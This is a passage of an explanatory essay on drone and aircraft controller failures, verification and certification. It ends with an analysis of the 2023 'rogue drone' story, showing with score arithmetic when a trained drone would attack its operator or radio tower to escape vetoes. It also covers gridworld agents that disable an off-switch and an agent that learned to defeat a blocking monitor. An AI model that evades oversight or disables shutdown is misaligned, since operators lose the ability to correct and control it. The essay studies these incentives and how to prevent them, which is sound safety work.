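throttle = 0.5 + 0.3e − 0.1v + 0.1 × (accumulated sum of e)

Suppose the target is 1 m above the ground, and somebody holds the drone on the ground for five seconds after switching it on. The error stays at 1 m, so the accumulated sum reaches 5 and the integral term reaches 0.5. The formula now gives a throttle of 1.3, but the throttle can't go above 1, so the motors run at full power.

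When the person lets go, the drone shoots up. At the target height the error is zero, but the integral term is still about 0.5, and it can shrink only while the drone is too high and the error is negative. If thrust is proportional to throttle and there is no air drag, the drone rises about 2.3 m above its target and is still a third of a metre too high five seconds after release. If the integral term had been zero at release, the overshoot would have been about 0.4 m.

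A common remedy is to stop the sum from growing while the throttle is at its limit. Here the sum stops growing after two seconds, when the integral term is 0.2, and the overshoot falls to about 1.2 m. To reduce it further, the programmer has to think of this particular situation and write a rule for it, such as "do not accumulate error before take-off".

Windup resembles the failures of trained controllers in that the designer was thinking of a drone in flight, and the drone was on the ground. But an engineer can work out the whole sequence by hand from the formula, and textbooks warn about it. A network with no memory of earlier steps, like those Koch and colleagues trained, can't wind up, but it also has no accumulated sum with which to correct for a weak battery.

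### Bugs in PX4 and ArduPilot

Not all recorded faults are textbook ones. *Avis* (2021) examined 394 bug reports that the developers of the two main open-source autopilots resolved between 2016 and 2019, 206 from ArduPilot and 188 from PX4. It excluded 29 that concerned programming tools and another 150 that were duplicates, false alarms, unrelated to the control software or too vague to reproduce, which left 215 bugs.

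The bugs studied in programmed controllers fall into four groups by cause. In a semantic bug, the drone does something logically wrong although no hardware has failed. A sensor bug appears when a sensor fails and the software handles the failure badly. Memory bugs come from mistakes in how the program stores data, and the remaining group includes timing errors between parts of the program that run at once. Some bugs had no visible effect, some made the drone jerk in flight, and the worst made it crash or fly away. Some appeared with the standard settings and hardware, without the user doing anything unusual.

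Semantic bugs are the closest match to the unintended behaviour of trained controllers, since the machine works but the logic is wrong. However, a semantic bug arises because a programmer made a mistake or overlooked a case and testing missed it, not because a search selected it for raising a score.

The count can't show that programmed autopilots are less reliable than networks, because PX4 and ArduPilot have many users who report faults in public, while most research networks fly a few dozen times in one laboratory. A neural controller also depends on this kind of software. The network of Hegre and colleagues ran inside PX4, so a bug in PX4's state estimator would have given it wrong inputs.

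People are still finding new faults in these programs. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) is about automating the search for logic flaws in open-source autopilots. It builds on earlier work, including tools that look for missing input checks and tools that look for settings the autopilot accepts as valid even though they make the vehicle misbehave.

### Two delivery drones that switched off in the air

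On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing its MK30 delivery drone at a range in Oregon. One drone dropped its package, flew back to the landing pad and began to descend. At 217 feet (66 m), it cut the power to all six propellers and fell. Four minutes later a second drone did the same at 183 feet (56 m), according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). Nobody was hurt, but without air drag, a fall from 66 m takes under four seconds and ends at about 130 km/h.

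The drones measured their height with lidar, which times reflected laser light. Faulty readings indicated that the drones had landed, so the software stopped the propellers, as it should after a landing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the probable cause of the accident as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", according to RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the board's record.

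Bloomberg initially reported that rain had interfered with the sensors, but the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day, according to Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. Earlier Amazon drones had backup landing sensors, which the company removed from the MK30. Bloomberg's sources thought the backup sensors would probably have prevented the shutdown. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented an accident, according to Futurism's *Droning On*.

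None of these accounts attributes the shutdown to a trained network. The rule "if the drone has landed, stop the propellers" is sensible because it protects people standing near a landed drone. It became dangerous because the program relied on one reading and did not check whether the drone could plausibly have landed. A drone descending normally can't drop 66 m in an instant, and a second rule could have checked for such a drop.

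The two drones were also of the same type and crashed four minutes apart. Because identical software fails in the same way, sending up a second drone gave no protection, just as voting could not protect Feldt's brake programs from a fault in their shared simulator.

### Proving something about a controller

Tests had not caught the lidar fault before those flights. Each test covers one flight, and the next flight may start slightly differently. Reachability analysis instead computes where a vehicle could go from a range of starting points at once.

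If the height error in the two-gain controller above is between 0.5 and 2 m, the extra throttle must be between 0.1 and 0.7. One calculation therefore covers every error in that range. A program can feed the range of throttles into the equations of motion to get a range of heights and speeds for the next moment, then repeat. If none of the resulting ranges includes a crash, no flight from those starting points can crash, provided the equations are right.

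The ranges tend to grow too wide. If x lies between −1 and 1, then x − 0.9x lies between −0.1 and 0.1. But a program that treats x and 0.9x as unrelated allows x to be 1 while 0.9x is −0.9, so it gets a range of −1.9 to 1.9, which is 19 times too wide. After a few such steps the range is so wide that the proof fails, even if the controller is safe. Better tools track how the quantities depend on each other, which takes more computing.

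#### A proof about the Crazyflie

In *Inner and Outer Reachability for the Verification of Control Systems*, Goubault and Putot (2019) applied this method to the Crazyflie's hand-written controller, which uses proportional and integral terms, together with the full equations of the drone's motion. The drone had to climb to 1 m while its commanded roll rate went from 0 to 1 degree per second. Its starting height could be off by up to 0.2 m either way, and its starting roll and pitch rates by up to 0.5 degrees per second.

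They proved that the roll rate never exceeds 1.4 degrees per second in the first five seconds, from any of those starting points. The calculation took 6.3 seconds on a laptop. They also computed inner ranges, which contain only states that the drone can reach, and this took 996 seconds in all. The drone is safe if the outer range contains no dangerous state, while a dangerous state in the inner range means that some flight does reach it. If a dangerous state is in the outer range but not the inner one, the calculations don't show whether the drone can reach it.

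This was a gentle manoeuvre in a mathematical model without wind, and the result does not cover a flip. It does show that proofs are practical for a complete small drone with a simple controller.

#### Nine networks out of 5,000

The same two researchers then joined a team that trained networks for the Crazyflie in simulation. The longer account of that work, *Reinforcement Learning with Formal Performance Metrics for Quadcopter Attitude Control* (Bernini, Bessa and colleagues, 2021), defines success with precise formulas. After each change of target, the turning speed must not overshoot by more than 10% of the change, and from a quarter of a second onwards it must stay within 5% of the target. Software checked these conditions on 100 simulated flights per network.

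Only 9 of about 5,000 networks met the specification. Even good ones had brief spikes in turning speed. The team traced these to false links between the axes, where an error on one axis changed the command for another. A network trained on roll alone, with PID controllers handling the other axes, had no spikes. The reward measured only the total distance from the target turning speeds, so a spike lasting a few hundredths of a second reduced it very little.

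The best network still did much better than a hand-tuned PID controller on most measures. The table shows the share of target changes each controller handled correctly.

| Simulated condition | Controller | Reached target in time | Stayed within 5% | Kept overshoot small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | PID | 71% | 1% | 100% |
| Normal | Network | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| One motor weakened by up to 20% | PID | 58% | 3% | 94% |
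| One motor weakened by up to 20% | Network | 94% | 82% | 93% |
| One motor weakened by up to 20% | Network trained for this | 91% | 79% | 90% |

The PID controller's 1% looks worse than it is. It failed because it was slow, taking 0.41 seconds on average to reach the target when the test for staying close began after 0.25 seconds. The comparison was also between the best of thousands of networks and a controller that people had designed once. In the last row, training with weakened motors and giving the network their strength as an input made the results slightly worse, and the team left the reason for later work.

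These measurements prove nothing about flights that were not tested. Bernini and colleagues also left reachability analysis of their networks for later. Goubault and Putot, in *RINO*, have since presented a tool that analyses networks in the control loop, but it needs smooth functions such as tanh, and the Crazyflie networks used ReLU, which is not smooth at zero. The published proof about this drone therefore concerns its hand-written controller.

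#### A quadrotor network that passed

Other tools have managed to check a quadrotor controlled by a neural network. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly comparison in which four tools worked on 12 control problems. One problem is a 1.4 kg quadrotor whose network has three hidden layers of 64 units, like MonoRace's. The drone starts up to 0.4 m from the origin in each direction, moving at up to 0.4 m/s along each axis. It must settle at a height between 0.94 and 1.06 m within five seconds.

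A tool called CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and had to split the starting conditions into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach succeeded only when the range of each of the six starting values was a hundred times narrower, which leaves one trillionth of the original volume.

The size of MonoRace's network would therefore not rule out a proof, but its update rate might. The quadrotor in the competition updates its command every 0.1 seconds, or 50 times in five seconds, while MonoRace would do so 2,500 times in the same time. The ranges can widen at every update. Sasaki and colleagues suspect this is why most tools failed on a pole-balancing problem with an update every 0.02 seconds. None of the tools could solve a spacecraft-docking problem in its original form, although simulated flights looked correct. The set of solved problems had hardly changed since the 2025 competition,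 though JuliaReach was faster, cutting one proof from 40 minutes to 14.

Training a network on whole ranges of inputs instead of single points can make it easier to verify. For a small wheeled robot that had to avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary network and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on ranges.

A proof also covers only the timing it assumes. One pendulum controller passed when the tools updated its command every 0.05 seconds, but failed in a fourth tool, immrax, which treats the network as reacting continuously. An engineer who moved that network to a faster computer and updated the command more often could therefore lose the guarantee.

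### The collision-avoidance networks

Researchers have analysed the ACAS Xu networks far more than any other aviation networks. ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. It has five possible outputs: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Its designers calculated the best output for each situation in advance and stored the results in tables of over 2 gigabytes, too large for older aircraft computers. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes a design that replaces the tables with 45 small networks totalling about 3 megabytes.

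There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous output and the time until the aircraft are at similar heights. Each network takes five numbers describing the encounter and returns a score for each possible output, and the system chooses the output with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, with about 13,300 weights and biases in total.

These networks copy a table that already existed, so no reward tempted them into anything. The question is whether they copied it well enough.

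#### What the proofs found

Each unit in a network of 300 ReLU units is either on or off, and the pattern of on and off units determines which linear formula the network applies. There are up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. That is too many to check one by one, so the tools rule out large groups at once. The problem is still hard in the worst case, and no known method is guaranteed to be quick for every network.

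*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports some reassuring results, with proofs for 177 regions of inputs. The network gave the right output throughout 125 of them. For the other 52, the proofs ruled out only particular wrong outputs.

Other checks failed, including a standard one for an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft itself. In that case, a network should never rate "clear of conflict" as the worst of its five outputs. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports that 34 of the 45 networks break this rule for some inputs. A standard tool stops at the first violation, so it does not show how much of the range of inputs covered by the rule is affected. The paper estimates that share, and in one network it is at least 2.35%.

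The likely result of this fault is an unnecessary turn rather than a collision, since the intruder is distant and slow. Such turns are a nuisance and might make operators trust the system less.

#### From single outputs to whole encounters

Checking for collisions means following both aircraft through an encounter, with the network giving new advice as they move. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions to see whether any ordinary encounter could lead to one. Their assumptions all favoured the system: the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed the advice at once, and the intruder flew straight. They still found encounters in which the aircraft collided while following the networks' advice.

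The networks came from an early prototype, so this result can't be used to judge the ACAS Xu tables. It does show that correct answers to isolated questions don't guarantee a safe flight. By contrast, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports a proof of safety for other networks, in two simplified systems modelled on the same family, one that advises on turns and one that advises on climbs.

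The 2026 competition also includes a version of the climbing system, and the tools found violations in it. The rule requires the aircraft to stay more than 100 feet above or below an intruder during the first ten seconds. In the hardest case, the intruder is 129 feet below and the aircraft starts out descending at 28.5 feet per second. The strongest pull-up in the model is a third of the acceleration of gravity, or 10.7 feet per second squared. Even if the aircraft pulls up that hard from the start, it is only 93 feet above the intruder after two seconds. If it starts out descending at 25.5 feet per second, it is 99.5 feet above, which still breaks the rule.

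No controller's advice could have satisfied the rule in those two cases. The aircraft are still 23 seconds from being close horizontally, so breaking the rule does not mean a near miss. The tools correctly found that the networks break the rule, but the rule itself is flawed. People write the property to be proved, just as they write the score for training, and they can make the same kind of mistake in both.

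#### How the methods have scaled

Tools for answering questions about a network alone have improved a lot. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports that when researchers first checked the ACAS Xu networks, a single question took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), an ACAS Xu question typically took between one second and two minutes, though some tools still failed on some questions.

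Proofs about whole flights are less advanced. The networks in the 2026 closed-loop competition had at most a thousand units, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Most of the drone controllers described so far would fit within those limits, but a network that flies from camera images would not. Even for a small network, somebody has to supply equations for the drone, the air and the sensors. MonoRace crashed because of an accelerometer that its simulator did not include, and a proof based on the simulator's equations would have left it out too.

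### A simple program that watches the network

If designers can't prove enough about a network, they can limit what it can do. A short hand-written program checks each of the network's commands and changes or replaces it when necessary. They then need to prove things only about the short program and can treat the network as unreliable. On the X-62A, a safety pilot with a switch did part of this job.

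The simplest version gives the network a small share of the control. Suppose the hand-written height rule flies the drone, and the network may add or subtract at most 0.1 of throttle:

throttle = 0.5 + 0.3e − 0.1v + n, where −0.1 ≤ n ≤ 0.1

If the network always adds 0.1, the drone settles 0.33 m above its target, because 0.3 × 0.33 cancels the addition. The worst network would reverse n at exactly the wrong moments, as a child pumps a swing. If thrust is proportional to throttle and there is no drag, this moves the drone at most about 0.56 m from its target. That bound holds for every network, however badly trained. The limit on n also restricts a good network that needs to make a large correction in a gust.

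A monitor can also leave the network in full control until danger is near, then hand over to a backup controller. It has to act early enough for the backup to succeed. A drone that brakes at 10 m/s² after a delay of 0.1 seconds needs

stopping distance = 0.1v + v² / 20

At 10 m/s this is 6 m, and at 20 m/s it is 22 m. To protect a drone from walls at 20 m/s, a monitor must take over 22 m away, when a good network might still have plenty of room to turn. On a race track it would stop the drone before almost every gate, unless it had the positions of the openings and was designed to let the network fly through them.

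Bernini and colleagues review a related method called shielding, in which the monitor corrects forbidden commands during training as well. The original version needs a complete model of the drone's surroundings. Later versions work with continuous motion but handle only simple limits, such as a maximum height. A rule such as "reach the pad before the battery runs out" is harder to enforce one command at a time.

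The monitor can also fail. If its sensors are wrong, it may do nothing or intervene when it shouldn't. Amazon's shutdown rule, a safety measure, brought down two drones that were flying normally. Giving the monitor its own sensors avoids some of this but adds weight and expense. Monitors also need testing like any other software. ArduPilot's Advanced Fail Safe module can end a flight after events such as a lost radio link, and *DesCert* (2022) used it as a trial case for tools that help certify aircraft software.

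### What regulators ask for

Regulators certify aircraft software mainly against a standard called DO-178C. Developers must write down what the software should do, trace each piece of code to one of those requirements, and show that their tests exercise the code. For the most critical software, the tests have to cover every decision in the program.

A network passes the last of these checks, code coverage, too easily, because its code is a loop of multiplications and additions and a single flight may run every line. The weights determine its behaviour, and no individual weight can be traced to a requirement such as "do not descend towards the other aircraft". The ACAS Xu networks could have had complete code coverage and still broken the rule about distant intruders.

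Regulators have therefore begun to ask for evidence about how developers made the network. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance on "learning assurance". Under this guidance, developers should define the operating conditions, show that the training data represent them, test on separate data, and check that the network still behaves correctly on the aircraft's computer. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on more formal specifications. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA favours starting with lower-risk uses and with networks whose weights stay frozen in operation. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint group to write a process standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

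ASTM F3269, a standard for monitors, describes how to bound the behaviour of a complex function with a simpler system that takes over when necessary. This approach suits learned controllers because most of the proof concerns the monitor and the backup.

EASA's 2024 guidance on learning covers networks that learn from examples and leaves reinforcement learning for a later edition. The SAE and EUROCAE group likewise planned its first standard around learning from examples with correct answers. The ACAS Xu networks fit, because their tables supply a correct answer for every situation. Swift, MonoRace and the Boston group's networks learned from a score in a simulator, so a developer who wanted to certify one would have no training data in the usual sense. The developer would instead have to provide evidence about the score and the simulator, where most of these networks' faults began.

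None of those drones needed such approval. US rules let people fly small drones, even commercially, without certifying the aircraft or its software. The rules limit the risk by restricting a drone's weight, how high it flies and where it flies.

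## The "rogue drone" story of 2023 and what a narrow controller could do

In May 2023 a US Air Force colonel told a London conference that a drone in a simulation had killed its operator because the operator kept cancelling its attacks. The story spread widely at the start of June, and the colonel then withdrew it. He later said the Air Force had never run such a simulation. But the story also includes a claim about scores, and simple arithmetic can show when a score would favour attacking the operator.

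### The talk and the correction

The speaker was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, who was working on self-flying F-16s. Robinson and Bridgewater (2023) summarised his talk in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, written for the host, the Royal Aeronautical Society. They put the summary under a heading about whether Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films, was already here.

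In their account, the drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator had to approve each strike. The drone earned points for destroying sites, so it earned nothing when the operator refused a strike. Hamilton said that the drone killed the operator because the operator was keeping it from its objective. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone instead destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

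Vice first reported this as a simulated test in which a drone had killed its operator. On the evening of 1 June it put quotation marks around "Kills" in its headline, and by 7.30 the next morning it had revised the story twice more to add the Air Force's denial and Hamilton's correction. An Instagram video posted on 2 June still said that the drone "had a mind of its own". Tuquero's (2023) fact-check for PolitiFact, *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation*, rated the claim false.

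In a correction also dated 2 June, the Society said that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. Hamilton added that the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, in reality or in simulation. But he said nobody would need to run the experiment to realise that the story described "a plausible outcome". An Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, also denied that the service had run any such simulation.

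The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* pointed out that headquarters might not know about every obscure test at Hamilton's base. Full Fact, in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023), could not check every simulation or find out where the thought experiment came from. But Hamilton was the only source for the story, and his correction left no evidence for it.

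### What the story requires

A trained controller would behave as Hamilton described only if several conditions held:

- The simulator contains an operator whom the drone can hit.
- The controller's inputs reveal where the operator is.
- Its outputs allow the attack.
- A veto costs points, and attacking the operator stops the vetoes.
- The attack happens by chance often enough in training for the algorithm to reinforce it.

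A simulator for attacking missile sites doesn't need to include a physical operator. A programmer can simulate vetoes with one line of code that cancels 40% of strikes at random, which leaves the drone no operator to shoot at. *Enter the Matrix* (2017), a study of robots that people can interrupt, shows how much a designer has to add before a robot can interfere with human control. Its simulated world is a small grid where a figure representing the human walks around and sometimes presses a red button. While the button is pressed, the robot moves away from the place where it earns its reward. The robot also has a "disable" action that works only in the cell with the button. The designers added these features to study the problem. A large war simulation might include command posts and radio towers for other reasons, but somebody would still have to connect them to the vetoes.

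A controller can meet the condition about inputs without sensing the operator. If the simulated operator always sits in the same place, the controller needs only the drone's own position, and training can teach it to fire at that spot. It would then miss a real operator who sat somewhere else.

The outputs are harder to explain if the drone needed permission to strike. Tom's Hardware's *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator* asked whether the operator had approved the attack on himself. The War Zone asked whether such a drone must have been able to rewrite its own parameters. It would not have needed to if the simulator let it fire unless the operator objected, because killing the operator would prevent any further objections. If each strike instead required a "yes", killing the operator would end the strikes and the points. Hamilton described an operator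 who says yes or no, which sounds more like the second arrangement. For the story to work, the drone must also be free to fire at things other than missile sites without asking.

### The arithmetic of a veto

Suppose a flight has ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator vetoes 40% of the strikes. A drone that obeys earns 60 points on average. If it removes the operator before the first strike, it earns 100. The trainers then add a 50-point penalty for harming the operator.

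| What the drone does | Original score | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the vetoes | 60 | 60 |
| Attacks the operator, then all ten sites | 100 | 50 |
| Destroys the radio tower, then all ten sites | 100 | 100 |

The penalty makes attacking the operator a losing choice, but attacking the tower still scores 40 points more than obeying. Krcah's change to the score for jumping creatures had failed in the same way.

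The penalty is also less secure than it looks. The gain from stopping the vetoes is

number of sites × points per site × share vetoed

and an attack pays whenever this exceeds the penalty plus any cost in time and weapons. For ten sites the gain is 40, so a penalty of 50 is enough. With twenty sites the gain is 80. A drone that obeys then earns 120, and one that kills the operator earns 200 − 50 = 150. Trainers who tested the penalty on short missions could therefore see the attack return on long ones.

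A high score has no effect on training until some flight earns it. Suppose a drone following nearly random commands hits the operator before the first strike in one flight out of 10,000. At that rate, the roughly 90,000 flights used to evolve the DelFly's behaviour tree would include about nine such accidents, and the five million simulated landings in one of Feldt's runs would include 500.

Timing makes the discovery harder. Early in training, the drone can't yet hit missile sites, so it gains nothing when the vetoes stop. By the time it can hit them, its commands are less random, so such accidents are rarer. The attack is much easier to find if the operator appears in the same list of objects as the missile sites, because a controller that has learned to hit whatever is on the list needs only a small change to hit the operator too.

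### Scoring the veto differently

The incentive arises because a vetoed site earns nothing, while a destroyed one earns 10 points whether or not the operator approved. The table compares other rules for the same ten sites. In every case, attacking the operator or the tower carries no penalty, and the drone can still fire after cutting the operator off.

| Scoring rule | Obeys the vetoes | Cuts off the operator first |
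|---|---|---|
| Vetoed sites earn nothing | 60 | 100 |
| Leaving a vetoed site alone earns 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Leaving a vetoed site alone earns 12 | 108 | 100 |
| Only strikes the operator approved earn points | 60 | 0 |
| Destroying a site the operator would have vetoed costs 10 | 60 | 20 |

If the drone gets the same reward for obeying a veto as for destroying a site, it gains nothing by cutting the operator off, and attacking to do so would waste time and a weapon. A reader of Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone* (2023), a post on an aviation blog, suggested rewarding obedience more than destruction. This also removes the reason to attack, but it makes a veto worth more points than a strike. If the drone could raise the share of vetoes from 40% to 60% by choosing doubtful sites, it would score 112 points instead of 108.

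If only approved strikes earn points, the controller can't score without the operator. Each veto still subtracts 10 points, so a controller that also reported how certain it was of a target would score higher by overstating its certainty. The last rule in the table requires a simulator that can compute what the operator would have decided, which is easy when a program generates the vetoes.

Designers can also block the attack without changing the score. The War Zone and Tom's Hardware both asked why the drone was able to fire at its own side. A short hand-written program between the controller and the weapon could prevent this, like the monitors that limit a flight network. If the program only banned attacks on the operator, the drone could still attack the tower. A rule that the weapon fires only at sites the operator has approved would protect both, along with anything else the designers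 forgot to list.

### A toy version, and a training method that ignores vetoes

Researchers had studied this incentive for years before Hamilton's talk. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) had a simulated agent cross a small warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing one point per step. A tile in the corridor stops the agent in half of all attempts and holds it there, still losing points, until the 100-step limit. A button away from the direct route disables this mechanism.

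*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which still uses the test, gives the scores for uninterrupted runs. The direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 points, and the detour to the button takes 12 steps and earns 38. An interrupted run earns −100, so the direct route averages (42 − 100) / 2 = −29, and pressing the button raises the average score by 67 points. The designers wanted an agent that leaves the button alone, but pressing it scores higher. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) has since applied the same test to language models.

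The agent in such a world can be far simpler than a flight network. In *Enter the Matrix* it is a table of numbers trained by a method called Q-learning. A system can therefore learn to disable an off-switch without general intelligence or any concept of a person. Its world must include a switch, an action that reaches it, and a score that rises after the switch is disabled.

Langlois and Everitt (2021) proved in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that whether the controller learns this also depends on the training method. A genetic algorithm compares only total scores, so if obedient candidates average 60 and disobedient ones 100, it keeps the disobedient ones.

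Q-learning instead estimates the value of each action in each situation, on the assumption that the best action will be available at the next step. Suppose the operator's veto replaces the command "fire" with "hold". Each vetoed strike is then recorded as a "hold" that earned nothing, while the estimate for "fire" stays at 10 because every strike that went ahead earned 10. The estimated value of a flight with ten sites is therefore 100 with or without an operator, so removing the operator does not raise this estimate.

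This protection depends on how the simulator carries out the veto. If the controller's "fire" command stands but the missile fails to launch, Q-learning records that firing often earns no reward, and the incentive returns. The protection also has a drawback, because a controller trained this way would not learn to avoid damage that stops it from carrying out its own commands.

Most of the networks in the earlier drone cases learned by PPO, a policy-gradient method. Leike and colleagues list such methods among those that respond to interruptions, although a simple change to the algorithm can sometimes prevent this. They also describe a remedy that continues an interrupted run in simulation, where the agent can still collect its points and so loses none by being interrupted.

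### Which of the earlier controllers could do it?

None of the drone and aircraft controllers described so far was trained with an operator who could veto its actions. They differ in how much else their training left out.

| Controller | What its inputs locate | What it commands | Who can cost it points in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldt's brake programs | The aircraft on the cable | Brake pressure | Nobody |
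| DelFly behaviour tree | Walls and a window | Rudder | Nobody |
| Neuroflight | Nothing | Four motors | Nobody |
| MonoRace | The next two gates | Four motors | Nobody |
| Competitive racing network | Gates and one opponent | Thrust and turning speeds | The opponent |
| AlphaDogfight agents | One opponent | Throttle and flight controls | The opponent |

The brake programs, the behaviour tree, Neuroflight and MonoRace could not have learned to attack an operator. A brake program could exploit a number its simulator mishandled, but none of its outputs could reach a person. MonoRace could hit someone who stepped onto the track, but its inputs would not show that the person was there, and its simulator contained no people.

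The racing network of Pasumarti and colleagues comes closest to the story, with a rival drone in place of the operator. Every condition then holds: the rival is in the simulator, the inputs give its position, contact is possible, its presence lowers the network's score, and every training race includes it. In one real race, the network took a wide line that forced its rival into a gate. The dogfight agents also learned to remove an opponent, though their designers had asked for that.

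A controller that fully matched the story would choose targets instead of setting motors, as these do, and would train in a war simulation that included its own side's people and equipment. It could still be a small network with fixed weights, but then it could not learn during a real mission that its operator was in the way, as the drone in Hamilton's account seems to do. The habit of attacking the operator would have to develop in training. The average score would climb from 60 towards 100, and anyone who replayed a flight would see why, as Feldt did with his brake programs.

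A controller needs much less to harm people by accident than to harm them on purpose. The agent that lifted the X-62A's crew out of their seats probably needed no input about the crew, only a training score that left out their comfort. No training score was involved when Amazon's two delivery drones fell from the sky.

### A fair warning and a misleading picture

Several specialists thought the story was useful. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, a former naval officer, said in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023) that it showed why the military tests in simulation, and that she was glad people like Hamilton worried about such cases. Michael Horowitz, then head of the Pentagon's policy office for emerging capabilities, took it as evidence that the department thinks about safety before it builds anything.

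If a designer rewards a drone for destroying sites but not for obeying vetoes, the score favours silencing the operator, and penalising one way of doing so leaves the others open. Langlois and Everitt cite a related experiment by Saunders and colleagues, in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a second trained program meant to block its dangerous actions.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said the events could not have happened as described. He said the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons would have caught anything like this. His objection is about the review process and doesn't rule out that the score could produce the behaviour. The missing "yes" is a stronger reason to doubt the details.

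Hamilton's wording also suggested a machine that understood its situation. He said the system "started realising" that the operator was a problem, and the Society's summary referred to its "higher mission". Vice compared it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary and very powerful AI that removes anyone who stops it from making more paperclips. Paul Scharre, who writes about military AI at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that surprises in reinforcement learning tend to come from a system following its instructions literally or finding a loophole in its reward, and rarely from one that understands its situation and turns on its controller. His example was a program that learned to pause Tetris just before losing, so that it never lost.

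A drone that resented its operator might attack even when doing so lowered its score. In the ten-site example, by contrast, training stops favouring the attack once the penalty exceeds 40 points, or once obeying a veto earns as many points as destroying a site. If the operator never vetoes anything, the drone scores 100 points with or without the attack, which only wastes a missile.
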